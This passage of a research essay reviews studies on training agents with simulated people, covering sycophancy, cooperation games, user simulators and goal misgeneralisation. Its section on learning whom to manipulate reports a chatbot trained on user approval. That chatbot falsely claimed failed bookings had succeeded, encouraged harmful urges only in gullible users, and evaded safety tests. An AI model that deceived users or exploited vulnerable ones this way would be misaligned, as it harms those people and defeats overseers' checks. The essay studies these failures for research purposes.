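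Even a frank person agrees when the other person is right, so agreement isn't always a fault. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore count only inappropriate agreement, where a model endorses something it should have corrected or resisted. A learning agent needs characters who object when it has done something wrong, though they don't have to be stern.

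### Where the agreement comes from

Sharma and colleagues suspected that preference training makes models too agreeable. They took 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared and had GPT-4 describe them in terms of 23 features, such as whether an answer was truthful or matched the user's views. They then estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred, although truthfulness also helped. No feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

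As with the forgiving replies earlier, training could in principle magnify a small advantage like this. But when Sharma and colleagues selected answers using the preference model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased. They concluded only that human preferences probably contribute to sycophancy.

Later studies suggest that people's preference for agreeable answers explains less of models' agreeableness than many researchers assumed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared preferred and rejected answers in three collections of human judgments. The preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one more often than the reverse, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, but the most common result was a tie. Much of the preference for agreement arose where agreement was appropriate. When users made indefensible moral claims, voters on the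 public website Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by 23 points, while annotators recruited in five countries for their diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, measured sycophancy after each stage of training in three small models whose developers had published the intermediate versions. One of their tests was *ELEPHANT* (2025), which measures how far a model protects a person's self-image when giving advice. The average scores, in percent, were:

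| Model | After learning to predict text | After imitating example answers | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 |
| OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 |
| Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Most of the increase came before preference training. Across three tests and three models, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. But many of the example answers came from other models that had gone through preference training, so human preferences may have entered through those answers. All three models are also much smaller than the leading ones.

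Part of the jump may be ordinary courtesy. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival test, objects that *ELEPHANT* treats acknowledging someone's feelings as a sign of sycophancy. Replies written to be as cold as possible passed *ELEPHANT*, but most failed the rival test's check for the right amount of validation.

Running the town on a model that has only learned to predict text may not avoid the problem. Yang and colleagues found that such models abandoned a correct answer under pressure in 59–78% of cases, compared with 51–61% after the same models had been trained to imitate example answers. Training on personas may not help either, because the example data that most strongly activated the models' internal representation of sycophancy tended to be about personas. Those texts were also full of words like "pleased" and "glad", so the measurement may partly reflect cheerfulness.

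The town's software can also push characters to agree. In tests of 14 models, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a profile of the user directly before the user's message raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. A generative agent's software does something similar when it adds memories of Ada to Isabella's prompt. The effect might differ if those memories are mostly complaints, but the study didn't test this.

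Judge models can also make a learner too agreeable. The same researchers trained a small model with judges whose instructions stressed values such as supportiveness and social harmony. It agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the instructions played those values down. The researchers had picked these values because they seemed likely to have this effect; some randomly chosen values raised the rate and others lowered it. Still, a designer who tells a judge to reward Ada for being supportive may get a learner that never disagrees.

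### Taking the wrongdoer's side

The most direct comparison with people comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026). They asked 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini and Llama, for advice on personal matters, and counted how often the answers endorsed what the person had done or was planning. Averaged over three sets of requests, the models endorsed the person's actions or plans 49% more often than people did.

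On ordinary requests for advice, 39% of the human answers were endorsements, and the models' rate was 48% higher. (The paper's labels suggest this means 48 percentage points, which would put the models at about 87%.) The second set came from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Cheng and colleagues chose 2,000 posts whose writers the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases. The human rate is 0% by construction because it reflects the forum's verdict, not each reader's opinion. The third set consisted of statements about harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, and the models endorsed 47% of them.

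In these tests the model hears one side of a story about somebody else, so it is more like Tom listening to Ada's account of the party than like Isabella, who was there. If Tom takes Ada's side half the time when she was clearly at fault, she can make up for the approval she lost with Isabella by telling the story to the neighbours. Newer models than the ones in this study may be franker.

Cheng and colleagues also measured how such answers affect people. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The chatbot endorsed the actions of some participants and disapproved of the actions of the others. Those it endorsed were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In two experiments with imagined conflicts, the reductions were 28% and 21%. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50%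 apologised or admitted fault after an endorsement, compared with 75% after disapproval.

The participants nevertheless rated the endorsing answers as better, trusted their source more and were 13% more willing to come back to it. The study had no neutral chatbot for comparison, because people tended to take neutral answers as agreement, so it can't separate the harm done by endorsement from the good done by disapproval. But a designer only needs to compare the two chatbots, and that comparison suggests that a frank companion makes people readier to apologise than a flattering one does. The participants were adults who had been apologising since childhood, though, whereas Ada would be learning to do it for the first time.

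### Cooperation games

Games with payoffs show how a model behaves towards a partner, not just how it talks about bad conduct when giving advice. Models differ widely in these games, and only some are too nice.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. With the usual payoffs, each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. People typically cooperate 20–50% of the time in such experiments. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) had 12 small open models play ten rounds against copies of themselves. Ten of the models cooperated more than people do, in 73–100% of rounds, and the other two cooperated less, in 0% and 7%. A simple reinforcement learner from the 1990s, which contains no information about people, cooperated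 42% of the time.

Many models also seem to change their behavior less than people do when they won't meet a partner again. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), human players cooperated 56.1% of the time when they kept the same partner and 28.5% when their partners changed. The largest drop for any model was 5 points, from 93% to 88%. Qwen cooperated in every round of both versions, and two other models cooperated more when partners changed. An agent that learned by playing with these models would have little chance to discover that people cooperate less with someone they won't meet again.

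The leading commercial models vary at least as widely. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) reports cooperation rates from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6, compared with about 37% for people playing a single round. Models that cooperated more didn't necessarily demand less when they bargained, so a designer can't judge from one game how generous a character will be in general.

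Reasoning before acting often makes models less cooperative. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), reasoning models became free-riders in public goods games, where players contribute to a shared pot that benefits everyone. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025), which compares reasoning and non-reasoning models from the Gemini, DeepSeek and Claude families, also links reasoning with selfish play. In an extreme case, Bin Tareaf found that telling one Qwen model to reason step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 percentage points. But the only model in his study that was specially trained to reason still cooperated 73% of the time.

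Small changes to the prompt can matter as much as the choice of model. Listing the same two actions in the opposite order lowered another Qwen model's cooperation by 58 points. Giving characters a self-interested persona eliminated cooperation in two models that had cooperated in every round. A designer who wants a somewhat selfish neighbour may therefore get one who never cooperates.

The ultimatum game may be the most revealing game for a learner. One player proposes how to divide 100 points, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. People tend to refuse very unequal offers, so a greedy proposer risks getting nothing. One of Bin Tareaf's models accepted every offer, even 10 points in a version where refusing would have given it 40. Two others refused almost every offer, however generous. A learner that played against any of these models would get no benefit from making a fair offer.

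### Ada's choice, with invented numbers

Approval reward, the drive to be well thought of, runs into the same problem. Suppose that Ada can share some work fairly with a partner or leave most of it to them, and that the selfish choice gains her 0.3. Her total reward is

reward = w × approval + material gain

where w is the weight her designers give to approval, here 1. The approval figures below are invented to show the effect and don't come from any experiment.

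| Partner | Approval if fair | Approval if selfish | Total reward if fair | Total reward if selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Flatterer | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.15 |

Ada learns to be fair with the frank partner and selfish with the flatterer. The flatterer likes fairness better, but only by 0.1, less than the 0.3 Ada gains by being selfish.

Her designers could increase the weight on approval. Fairness scores higher when the weight times the gap in approval exceeds 0.3. With the frank partner the gap is 0.6, so any weight above 0.5 is enough. With the flatterer the gap is 0.1, so the weight has to be more than 3.

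A weight that high makes every way of winning approval more valuable, including dishonest ones. Suppose Ada can earn an extra 0.15 of approval by telling an elaborate lie, with a penalty of 0.3 for the time and effort. At a weight of 1, the lie leaves her worse off, but at 3.1 the extra approval is worth 0.465, so she learns to tell it.

Small gaps also take longer to detect. If partners' moods vary randomly from day to day, the number of encounters Ada needs to notice a gap is inversely proportional to the square of its size, so a gap of 0.1 takes 36 times as many encounters as a gap of 0.6.

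Only the gap in approval between the two acts affects which one she chooses. A very warm partner whose approval is 1.0 for fairness and 0.4 for selfishness would teach her the same lesson as the frank one. The overall level of approval matters if she can choose her partner. She can earn at most 0.9 from the frank partner and 1.15 from the flatterer, so she would come to prefer flatterers, as Cheng's participants did.

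In a mixed town, the outcome depends on whether the agent can tell frank partners from flatterers. If she can't, she responds to the average gap, and fairness becomes the better choice once more than 40% of partners are frank. If she can, she treats each kind differently, and even a large majority of frank partners doesn't protect the flatterers.

### Learning whom to manipulate

Something very like this happened in an experiment reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. Another language model played the users and rated each reply positive or negative. The training algorithm made highly rated replies more likely and poorly rated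 ones less likely, and the researchers repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped improving.

The experiments used four situations in which bad behaviour could win good ratings. In one, the chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking system failed and the user couldn't see the failure. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded. In another, users described an urge to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated the chatbot highly if it encouraged them. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though the starting model almost never showed it.

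A chatbot learning to please users who all reward the wrong thing isn't very surprising, so the researchers made most users in the therapy-like conversations sensible and only a few susceptible. The background text described the susceptible users as gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while still giving the other 98% appropriate advice. It also learned to do this when the text didn't say outright that these users were gullible.

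The remedies were only partly effective:

- **Safety examples.** Williams and colleagues mixed ordinary safety training into the data, up to 75% of the total. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, but the chatbot scored better on standard safety tests, so it looked safer than it was.
- **A filter.** A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations that it considered harmful before the chatbot could train on them. This often helped. But in the booking task the chatbot stopped lying and began to talk users out of travelling instead, for example by bringing up the weather.
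- **Testing afterwards.** Existing tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were susceptible, the difference disappeared altogether.

The researchers built the situations so that manipulation would be rewarded, and they acknowledge that the simulated ratings don't represent real users in general. Their argument requires only that a small minority of real people react as the simulated users did. The result held for larger models, up to 27 billion parameters. They didn't test real users, but they cite a concurrent study by Wen and colleagues in which preference training led models to mislead real people who were checking the models' answers.

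The conversations in this experiment lasted only one or two exchanges, so nobody got as far as the airport and discovered they had no ticket. In a well-designed town, Isabella has a memory and neighbours who talk, so she could later find out that Ada had misled her and withdraw her approval. This would help only if Ada's training gave enough weight to later rewards. Williams and colleagues tried training over up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to show whether a longer horizon reduces manipulation or makes it worse.

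The designers should keep some gullible characters, because real populations include gullible people and Ada will have to treat them well, but give them friends who notice when someone takes advantage of them. The designers should also check separately how Ada treats her most trusting neighbours, since an average over the whole town could hide the one or two she has learned to exploit.

### Can designers make the characters difficult?

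Prompts can change how a model behaves, so designers could ask for less agreeable characters. *Beyond Cooperative Simulators* (2026) develops this idea the furthest. It starts from the problem that simulated customers push back far less than real customers do.

The method resembles the evolved persona generators described earlier, except that it aims to match real conversations. A program writes ten personas for each task, all with the same errand but different ways of pursuing it. It starts from four traits: brevity, scepticism, frustration and ambiguity. The search keeps versions of the program that score well on two measures: how often a classifier trained on real and simulated conversations labels the simulated customer as human, and how well the ten personas cover the range of real customers. Both measures use 19 features of the customer's messages, such as their length and how often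 they contain pushback or emotional words.

The simulator's evolved instructions are practical, such as leaving the order number out of the first message or answering one question at a time. The resulting customers include a distracted commuter and a sceptic who worries about privacy. When the researchers started from polite and patient traits instead, the search produced equally humanlike customers, which suggests that the friction came from the human data and not from the starting traits.

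Sixteen people then read conversations without knowing who had played the customer. They judged the evolved customers to be human 80.4% of the time, the real people 80.0%, and the standard simulator 46.5%. In shop tasks, the score for how closely simulated customers' reactions to errors resembled people's rose from 23 to 76 out of 100, close to the 82 for people themselves. But in a version that covered both airline and shop tasks, this score stayed at about 54, while people scored 92. This inconsistency matters because reactions to errors are the closest of these measures to disapproval.

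The researchers also trained two customer-service agents, one on conversations with standard customers and the other on a mixture of standard and evolved customers. In 239 live chats with 36 people, the agent trained on the mixture completed 36.4% of the tasks and the other completed 29.5%. The paper's figure of a 23% improvement is relative; the difference is 7 percentage points. If the chats were split evenly between the agents and are treated as independent, the standard error of the difference is about 6 points, so the result could easily be due to chance, although the paper's comparison within tasks looks stronger. The agent trained on the mixture also took unwanted actions in fewer chats (10.2% against 18.6%).

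These results are encouraging for an agent that has to cope with difficult people. They are less informative about learning from disapproval, because the agents learned by imitating successful conversations and never received a lower reward for displeasing a customer. The 19 features measure how customers write and how often they object, but not whether the agent deserved the objections.

That distinction matters for approval reward. Suppose Ada works with a prompted grouch whose approval is 0.3 when she is fair and 0.2 when she is selfish (these numbers are also invented). Selfishness brings her 0.5 in total and fairness 0.3, so she learns to be selfish, as she did with the flatterer. A character whose persona makes it impatient with everyone gives her practice in staying calm, but she can't learn anything about her own conduct from its impatience. The impatience may also fade, since difficult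 characters tend to drift back towards the helpful assistant during a long conversation.

Designers could test for this by playing the same scene twice with the same character, once after Ada kept her promise and once after she broke it, and measuring how much the character's approval changes. They could then put real people in the same two situations. If the people's approval fell by 0.6 and the character's by 0.1, making the character equally ruder in both scenes wouldn't help, because its approval would still fall by only 0.1.

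## What happens when an agent trained on simulated people meets real ones?

CollabLLM trained its assistant with only one user simulator, so nobody could tell whether a more lifelike one would have helped more. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (Suh, Raj and colleagues, 2026) trained the same assistant with several simulators in turn, keeping the training method and judge models the same, and then had people compare the results.

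### One assistant, four kinds of company

The assistant began as Qwen2.5-3B, a small chat model, and every simulator ran on a 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. Each simulated user had a goal that the assistant couldn't see, such as turning a website into a PDF. The goals came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations between people and OpenAI's chat models.

Three of the four were role-playing simulators:

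- The plain version wrote every message itself, using CollabLLM's instructions.
- Another version started with a real person's first message and improvised from there.
- The persona version also started with a real message, but usually had a randomly chosen persona as well, such as an impatient person or a careless typist.

Suh and colleagues fine-tuned the remaining simulator on about 269,000 WildChat conversations to predict what the person wrote next and when they left. It also started from real first messages.

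Each practice conversation had up to five exchanges. Two judge models read the conversation and the user's hidden goal, then rated the assistant's helpfulness from 0 to 10, and the average of their ratings was the reward. The training algorithm ran five conversations from each opening and made the assistant's replies in the better-scoring ones more likely. All five used the same persona, because otherwise a conversation with an impatient user might score badly through no fault of the assistant. Ada's designers could take the same precaution with her grumpier neighbours.

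### What 283 people preferred

Each participant in the human study had a piece of writing to produce: a blog post, a creative piece or a personal statement. Two anonymous assistants answered every message side by side. The participant chose the better answer, explained the choice, and continued from there for at least five rounds. With ties counted as half a win, the results were:

| Comparison | Win rate | 95% confidence interval |
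|---|---|---|
| Trained with the plain role-playing simulator, against untrained | 50.6% | 46.5–54.9% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against untrained | 58.1% | 54.3–61.8% |
| Trained with the fine-tuned simulator, against trained with the plain role-playing one | 57.3% | 53.4–61.1% |

Training with the role-playing simulator raised the judges' scores by 20 points out of 100, but people could not detect a difference. Training with the fine-tuned simulator gave a modest but clear improvement. Participants often called the resulting assistant natural and engaged, though some found its writing too long or too literary. The assistant it was compared with wrote complete, tidy drafts that many people found stiff and full of bullet points.

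The new result seems to contradict CollabLLM, which used the same instructions for its simulated user and produced an assistant that people liked better. But CollabLLM also used a larger assistant, a different base model for the simulated user, and a reward that included task success. Any of these might explain the difference, so the new result doesn't show that role-playing simulators are always useless.

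The study is also narrow. The assistants were small, the tasks were all writing in English, and the conversations were short. No assistant had anything like a social drive, and the simulated users' opinions didn't enter the reward. The users affected training only through their messages, which determined the situations the assistant practised in.

### Personas, real openings and larger models

The human study has another weakness. The plain role-playing simulator invented its opening messages, while the fine-tuned one used real ones, so the assistants had practised with different openings as well as different users. The participants never tried the assistants trained with the other two simulators. For those, the evidence comes from WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations in which the assistant writes the final reply. Three judge models that had played no part in training checked each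 reply against a list of requirements:

| Simulator used in training | Requirements met | Win rate against untrained |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.1% | |
| Plain role-playing | 53.6% | 55.4% |
| Role-playing with real openings | 56.6% | 59.9% |
| Role-playing with real openings and personas | 57.7% | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned | 61.5% | 68.4% |

Real openings helped more than personas did. The assistant trained with personas beat the one trained with real openings alone only 51.0% of the time, which is within the margin of error. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator beat both, 58.5% and 60.0% of the time, so its advantage doesn't come only from the openings. That advantage was largest in creative writing, role-playing and editing. There was no clear difference in maths or programming, where a correct answer depends less on the user.

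Using a larger model for the role-playing simulator didn't help. The assistant trained with the persona version beat the untrained one 61.3% of the time with the original base model, 60.0% with a newer one of about the same size, and 63.3% with one more than twice as large. These differences are too small to be meaningful. With fine-tuned simulators, the win rate rose with size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 68.4% at 14 billion and 75.0% at 32 billion.

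Suh and colleagues suggest that a stronger chat model writes more fluently without writing more like a user, whereas a larger fine-tuned model imitates real users more closely. The results only partly support the claim about fine-tuned models. The small, medium and large fine-tuned simulators gave each token of a real message a typical probability of about 21%, 24% and 25%. Prediction improved more from the small to the medium model, where the assistant hardly gained, than from the medium to the large, where it gained a lot. Each result comes from a single training run, and another run might have turned out differently. The overall ranking of the four simulators is more secure, because it stayed the same when the researchers repeated the experiment with an even smaller assistant.

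They also trained an assistant without any simulator, by having it write single replies in the middle of recorded conversations, which the same judges rated. On WildBench it did as well as the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator and better than all the others. The test favours this method because it also involves writing one reply to a recorded conversation. Still, designers who have real records might do better to use them directly than to have a chat model invent people. Records are less useful for approval reward, since the people in them can't react to anything Ada does.

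### Testing with an unfamiliar partner

A designer can detect some of these problems without recruiting anyone, by pairing a trained agent with simulators it has never met. Suh and colleagues tried every assistant with every simulator, and with a second fine-tuned simulator that none of them had practised with. It had learned from other WildChat conversations, mostly with newer chat models. These are the judges' scores out of 100:

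| Partner in the test | Untrained | Trained with plain role-playing | Trained with real openings | Trained with personas | Trained with fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain role-playing | 68.5 | 88.5 | 87.6 | 87.6 | 88.7 |
| Role-playing with real openings | 63.3 | 82.9 | 86.8 | 86.3 | 87.5 |
| Role-playing with personas | 63.1 | 79.8 | 82.0 | 83.8 | 84.8 |
| Fine-tuned | 60.9 | 72.9 | 78.2 | 80.3 | 82.5 |
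| Second fine-tuned | 61.1 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 82.8 |

When tested with the plain role-playing simulator, the assistants in the second and last columns of scores perform about equally well, at 88.5 and 88.7. With the second fine-tuned simulator, their scores are almost ten points apart. Testing only with cooperative partners can hide a weakness. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* similarly reports that simulated customers gave agents an "easy mode".

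The difference also grew as conversations got longer. When Suh and colleagues tested with the fine-tuned simulator, the assistant that had practised with it and the one that had practised with real openings both scored lower in longer conversations, but the score of the one trained on real openings fell much faster. Ada's friendships would involve far more than five exchanges.

Cross-simulator testing can rank agents correctly and still overstate their improvement. The assistant trained with the plain role-playing simulator kept 12 of its 20 points of improvement when tested with the second fine-tuned simulator, but people noticed no improvement. One possible reason is that the assistant learned what the judges score highly, since this test used the same judges as the training.

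### Cooks who could work only with themselves

Researchers studying cooperative games encountered the same problem before chatbots became common. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) used a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*, in which two cooks share a kitchen, put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, and deliver it on a plate. Both receive the same reward for each delivery.

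One way to train a cook is self-play, in which the agent practises with copies of itself. Self-play had produced expert players of Go and other competitive games, where an opponent's mistakes only make winning easier, but in a cooperative game a partner's mistakes can lower the agent's own score. In an example from the paper, an agent in a competitive game expects 3 points and gets 7 when the human makes a poor move, while an agent in a cooperative game expects 8 and gets 1.

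Carroll and colleagues compared self-play with training alongside a simple model that imitated human play, learned from about eight recorded games per kitchen. Sixty people then played with the agents. The agent trained with the human model scored significantly higher overall than the self-play agent, and higher than one trained in a group of agents that learned together. It outscored both in three of the five kitchens and did about as well as the better one in the other two.

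The self-play agents had learned customs that people didn't share. One used only the top pot and stood waiting for its soup while the human filled the bottom one. In a ring-shaped kitchen, agents would walk in only one direction and kept colliding with people until the people gave way. But people also learned to work around the agents' habits, so the agents' scores probably overstate how adaptable they were.

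Carroll and colleagues considered another explanation, which they thought unlikely. The model that imitated human play was more erratic than a self-play agent, so practising with it might have made the other agent good at handling unusual situations, whether or not those resembled anything people do.

### Variety in place of human data

Two years later, a DeepMind team obtained a result that makes this explanation more plausible. In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) trained 32 cooks separately through self-play and saved a copy of each before training, halfway through and at the end. They then trained a new agent with all 96 copies, a method they called Fictitious Co-Play. Cooks trained separately settle on different customs, and those that haven't finished training are as clumsy as beginners.

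In a study with 114 people, teams with this agent delivered more soup than teams with a self-play agent or with an agent trained on an imitation of human play, and people preferred it as a partner. The clumsy partners turned out to be essential. Without the unfinished versions, deliveries with a simulated human fell from 10.6 to 4.7 per game. Adding more cooks of the same kind soon stopped helping:

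| Separately trained cooks | Deliveries per game with a simulated human |
|---|---|
| 4 | 8.4 |
| 16 | 10.2 |
| 32 | 10.6 |
| 128 | 10.8 |

The levelling off resembles the effective number of neighbours in Ada's town, where extra characters with a common base model add little.

The result shows that partners can be useful without resembling people, but it isn't strong evidence that human data is unnecessary. The model that imitated human play was trained on half of a collection with only five games per kitchen. A cook also has only six possible actions, so 96 partners can cover much of what might happen in a small kitchen. They could cover only a tiny fraction of what people say to one another, which may be why a large collection of real messages helped so much in the chatbot study.

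A varied set of simulated partners can also lack preferences that real people have. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) describes a kitchen where onion soup is quicker to make than tomato soup. Every cook trained by self-play therefore makes onion soup, and an agent trained with these cooks ruins the plans of a person who dislikes onions and wants tomato soup. Training more of these cooks won't produce one that prefers tomatoes, because they all maximise the same reward.

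Even agents trained with an imitation of human play could be fragile. *OvercookedV2* (2025) reports that in the simplest kitchen, these agents stopped making progress when people did something slightly unusual, such as putting plates on several counters. The agents stood in corners or repeatedly picked up an onion and put it down.

Recent methods vary the surroundings as well as the partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (Kang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) argues that varied partners alone often aren't enough. It creates virtual variants of the game by blocking some of its states, and reports good results with human partners. *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) trains one agent with many partners in many computer-generated kitchens. It also trains the agent to predict what will happen next, which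 the agent can do well only if it anticipates its partner.

This agent played with 73 people in two kitchens it had never seen. They scored higher with it than with agents trained by five other methods, and they rated it the most adaptable and least frustrating. A simpler game, in which two players had to meet at one of two locations, showed why the agent needed to train with varied partners as well as in varied places. An agent that had practised in many places, but only with itself, coped with new places. But with a new partner in a new place, it scored about half as much as the agent trained with varied partners. So moving Ada from town to town wouldn't by itself prepare her for new people.

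Language models can supply the variety too. *PopGen* (2026) describes diverse ways of playing in words and then turns the descriptions into programs that play that way. Agents trained with these partners cooperated better with unfamiliar ones in all four games tested, but the method has not yet been tested with people. Neither has the method in *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026), which gives simulated partners human limits on perception and movement. These partners play somewhat like people but vary less. The planned human study will also check whether designers can rely on tests with unfamiliar simulated partners to rank agents as people do.

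### How overfitting to partners works

In machine learning, overfitting means learning peculiarities of the training data that don't hold elsewhere. For these agents, the training data includes the partners. Training looks for the behaviour b that maximises

average reward = Σ over kinds of partner k of P(k) × S(b, k)

P(k) is how common partners of kind k are in training, and S(b, k) is the reward that behaviour b earns with them. The mix of kinds is different among real people, so the best behaviour may be different too. If a kind of person never appears in training, training doesn't reward the agent for treating that kind of person well.

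Suppose that Ada can apologise plainly or with a lot of flattery. A plain apology earns 0.5 from everyone. Flattery earns 1 from most people but −2 from those who find it insincere. With invented shares, the averages are:

| | Share who find flattery insincere | Plain apology | Flattery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 2% | 0.5 | 0.94 |
| Real people | 40% | 0.5 | −0.2 |

Ada learns to flatter, and real people respond badly to it. She might learn to make an exception for the 2%, but only if she can recognise them before she speaks and meets them often enough. A chatbot learned a similar distinction when it manipulated only its gullible users.

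Flattery stops being the better choice once more than one character in six finds it insincere. So the town can fall short of the true figure of 40%, as long as it includes enough of the reactions that would change what Ada should do. This would explain why Strouse's clumsy cooks were useful although they weren't much like people, and why the onion cooks didn't prepare an agent for someone who wanted tomato soup. It also suggests that designers should worry less about whether characters make typing errors and more about which human reactions are missing.

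### From skills to social motives

None of these agents' rewards depended on anyone's feelings. The cooks earned points for soup and the assistants earned scores from judges, so unrepresentative partners could only teach them bad ways of reaching a fixed goal. With approval reward, the characters' reactions are part of the reward. If the characters admire flattery, Ada learns that flattery works, and she may also come to want to be a flatterer. Overfitting should therefore be at least as serious for social motives as it was for cooking, though no experiment has measured it.

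Ada has one advantage over the cooks and assistants. They had finished learning before they met people, but she is Byrnes's kind of learner and would go on learning. If her drives respond to real people, every cold reaction to her flattery would be a correction. But interactions with real people are slow, and she would have years of contrary experience. In the simple model of socialisation described earlier, a habit takes longer to undo the more experience lies behind it. While she learned, the people she met would have to put up with her mistakes.

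It is also harder to simulate people's responses to a learner that starts from nothing than to an assistant. Suh and colleagues warn that a fine-tuned simulator has learned how people respond to ordinary chatbot replies. As training changes the assistant, its replies may become unlike any in the simulator's training data, so the simulator's responses become less realistic and the assistant can learn to exploit them. Ada's early behaviour would be stranger than any chatbot's, so the characters' reactions would be guesses at how people would respond.

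Suh and colleagues suggest starting simulated conversations partway through real ones and continuing for only a few turns, so that errors have less time to build up. That would suit lessons about a single remark, but not lessons about friendship, since an agent that sees only a few turns ahead can't learn how its actions turn out later. They also suggest letting the partly trained agent talk to real people from time to time and retraining the simulator on what those people say. Ada could spend an occasional afternoon with people during her upbringing, and her designers could use the recordings to correct the characters before she returned to the town. This would require some of the human time that simulation was supposed to save, but that time would go to the situations that the characters handle worst.

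## Would the agent come to care about people, or only about characters?

If Ada left the town and got on well with everyone she met, her designers still wouldn't know what she valued. She might care about the people, or only about something she also got from the characters, such as friendly messages. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent acts skilfully in a new environment but pursues a goal that nobody intended.

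### An agent that ran past the coin

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) documented a simple case in CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the agent still dodged the enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

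The reward function was correct, since the agent got points only for the coin. But an agent whose goal was the coin and one whose goal was to go right would have earned the same reward in training, and going right was apparently easier to learn. The training levels varied a great deal except in the position of the coin. Placing the coin at random in only 2% of the levels greatly improved the result. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level prepared the agent for coins in any position.

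In another of Langosco's experiments, an agent learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although nothing in its training favoured colour over shape. In similar mazes, Brown and Young found that shape usually mattered more (*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Designers evidently can't rely on intuition to predict which feature an agent will pursue.

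### Ada's idea of a person

Everyone Ada knew in the town had goals, remembered her, and reacted to what she did. They also wrote in full sentences, thanked her a lot, and replied after about two seconds. Her rewards were consistent with learning to care about either set of traits, but real people match only the first.

The LessWrong forum post *the shard theory alignment scheme* conjectures that reinforcement can build values only around concepts a system already has when the reward arrives. If so, while in the town Ada could learn to value only what she had met there, not humans as such, and her designers would have to hope that humans fitted the same concept.

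Brown and Young's way of measuring preferences shows how this could go wrong. They gave every object a score for each trained agent, so that

P(agent chooses A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The scores correctly predicted which object an agent would choose more often in about 90% of the pairs held back for testing. If Ada's concern for others worked the same way, she might give someone 1 point for having goals she can help with and 2 points for writing like a character (these numbers are invented). Suppose two strangers ask for help and she has time for only one. The character scores 3 and the tired person who typed "need help asap" scores 1, so she picks the character 88% of the time. If only the person had asked, she would have helped, and her designers would not have noticed her preference for characters.

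Her reward function might also stop working outside the town. In Concordia, it could read each character's stored feelings about her, but it couldn't read real people's feelings directly. The designers would have to switch to a judge model's estimates of those feelings just as she met her first humans. Using estimates from the beginning would avoid the switch but lose the more direct signal.

Selecting training situations by the agent's regret, which is the difference between the best achievable score and the score it gets, may help. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that ordinary random variation still produced wrong goals in simple grid worlds, while methods that select training environments by regret were more robust. A program could search for scenes where Ada's regret is highest, but only among scenes that the simulator can produce. If no character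 ever reacts as a hurt person would, the search can't find a scene that depends on that reaction.

### Should real people take part?

In a discussion with Jacob Cannell under the shard-theory post, when his essay on simboxes was still half-written, another commenter strongly supported testing agents in simulations first. But the commenter worried that the same "seed" (the design and code, without anything the agent has learned) might produce a well-behaved agent in a simulation and a dangerous one in the real world. The commenter asked whether Cannell would put actual humans into the simulation and, if so, how he would do it safely. Without them, the commenter argued, real people would be very unlike anything the agent had trained with.

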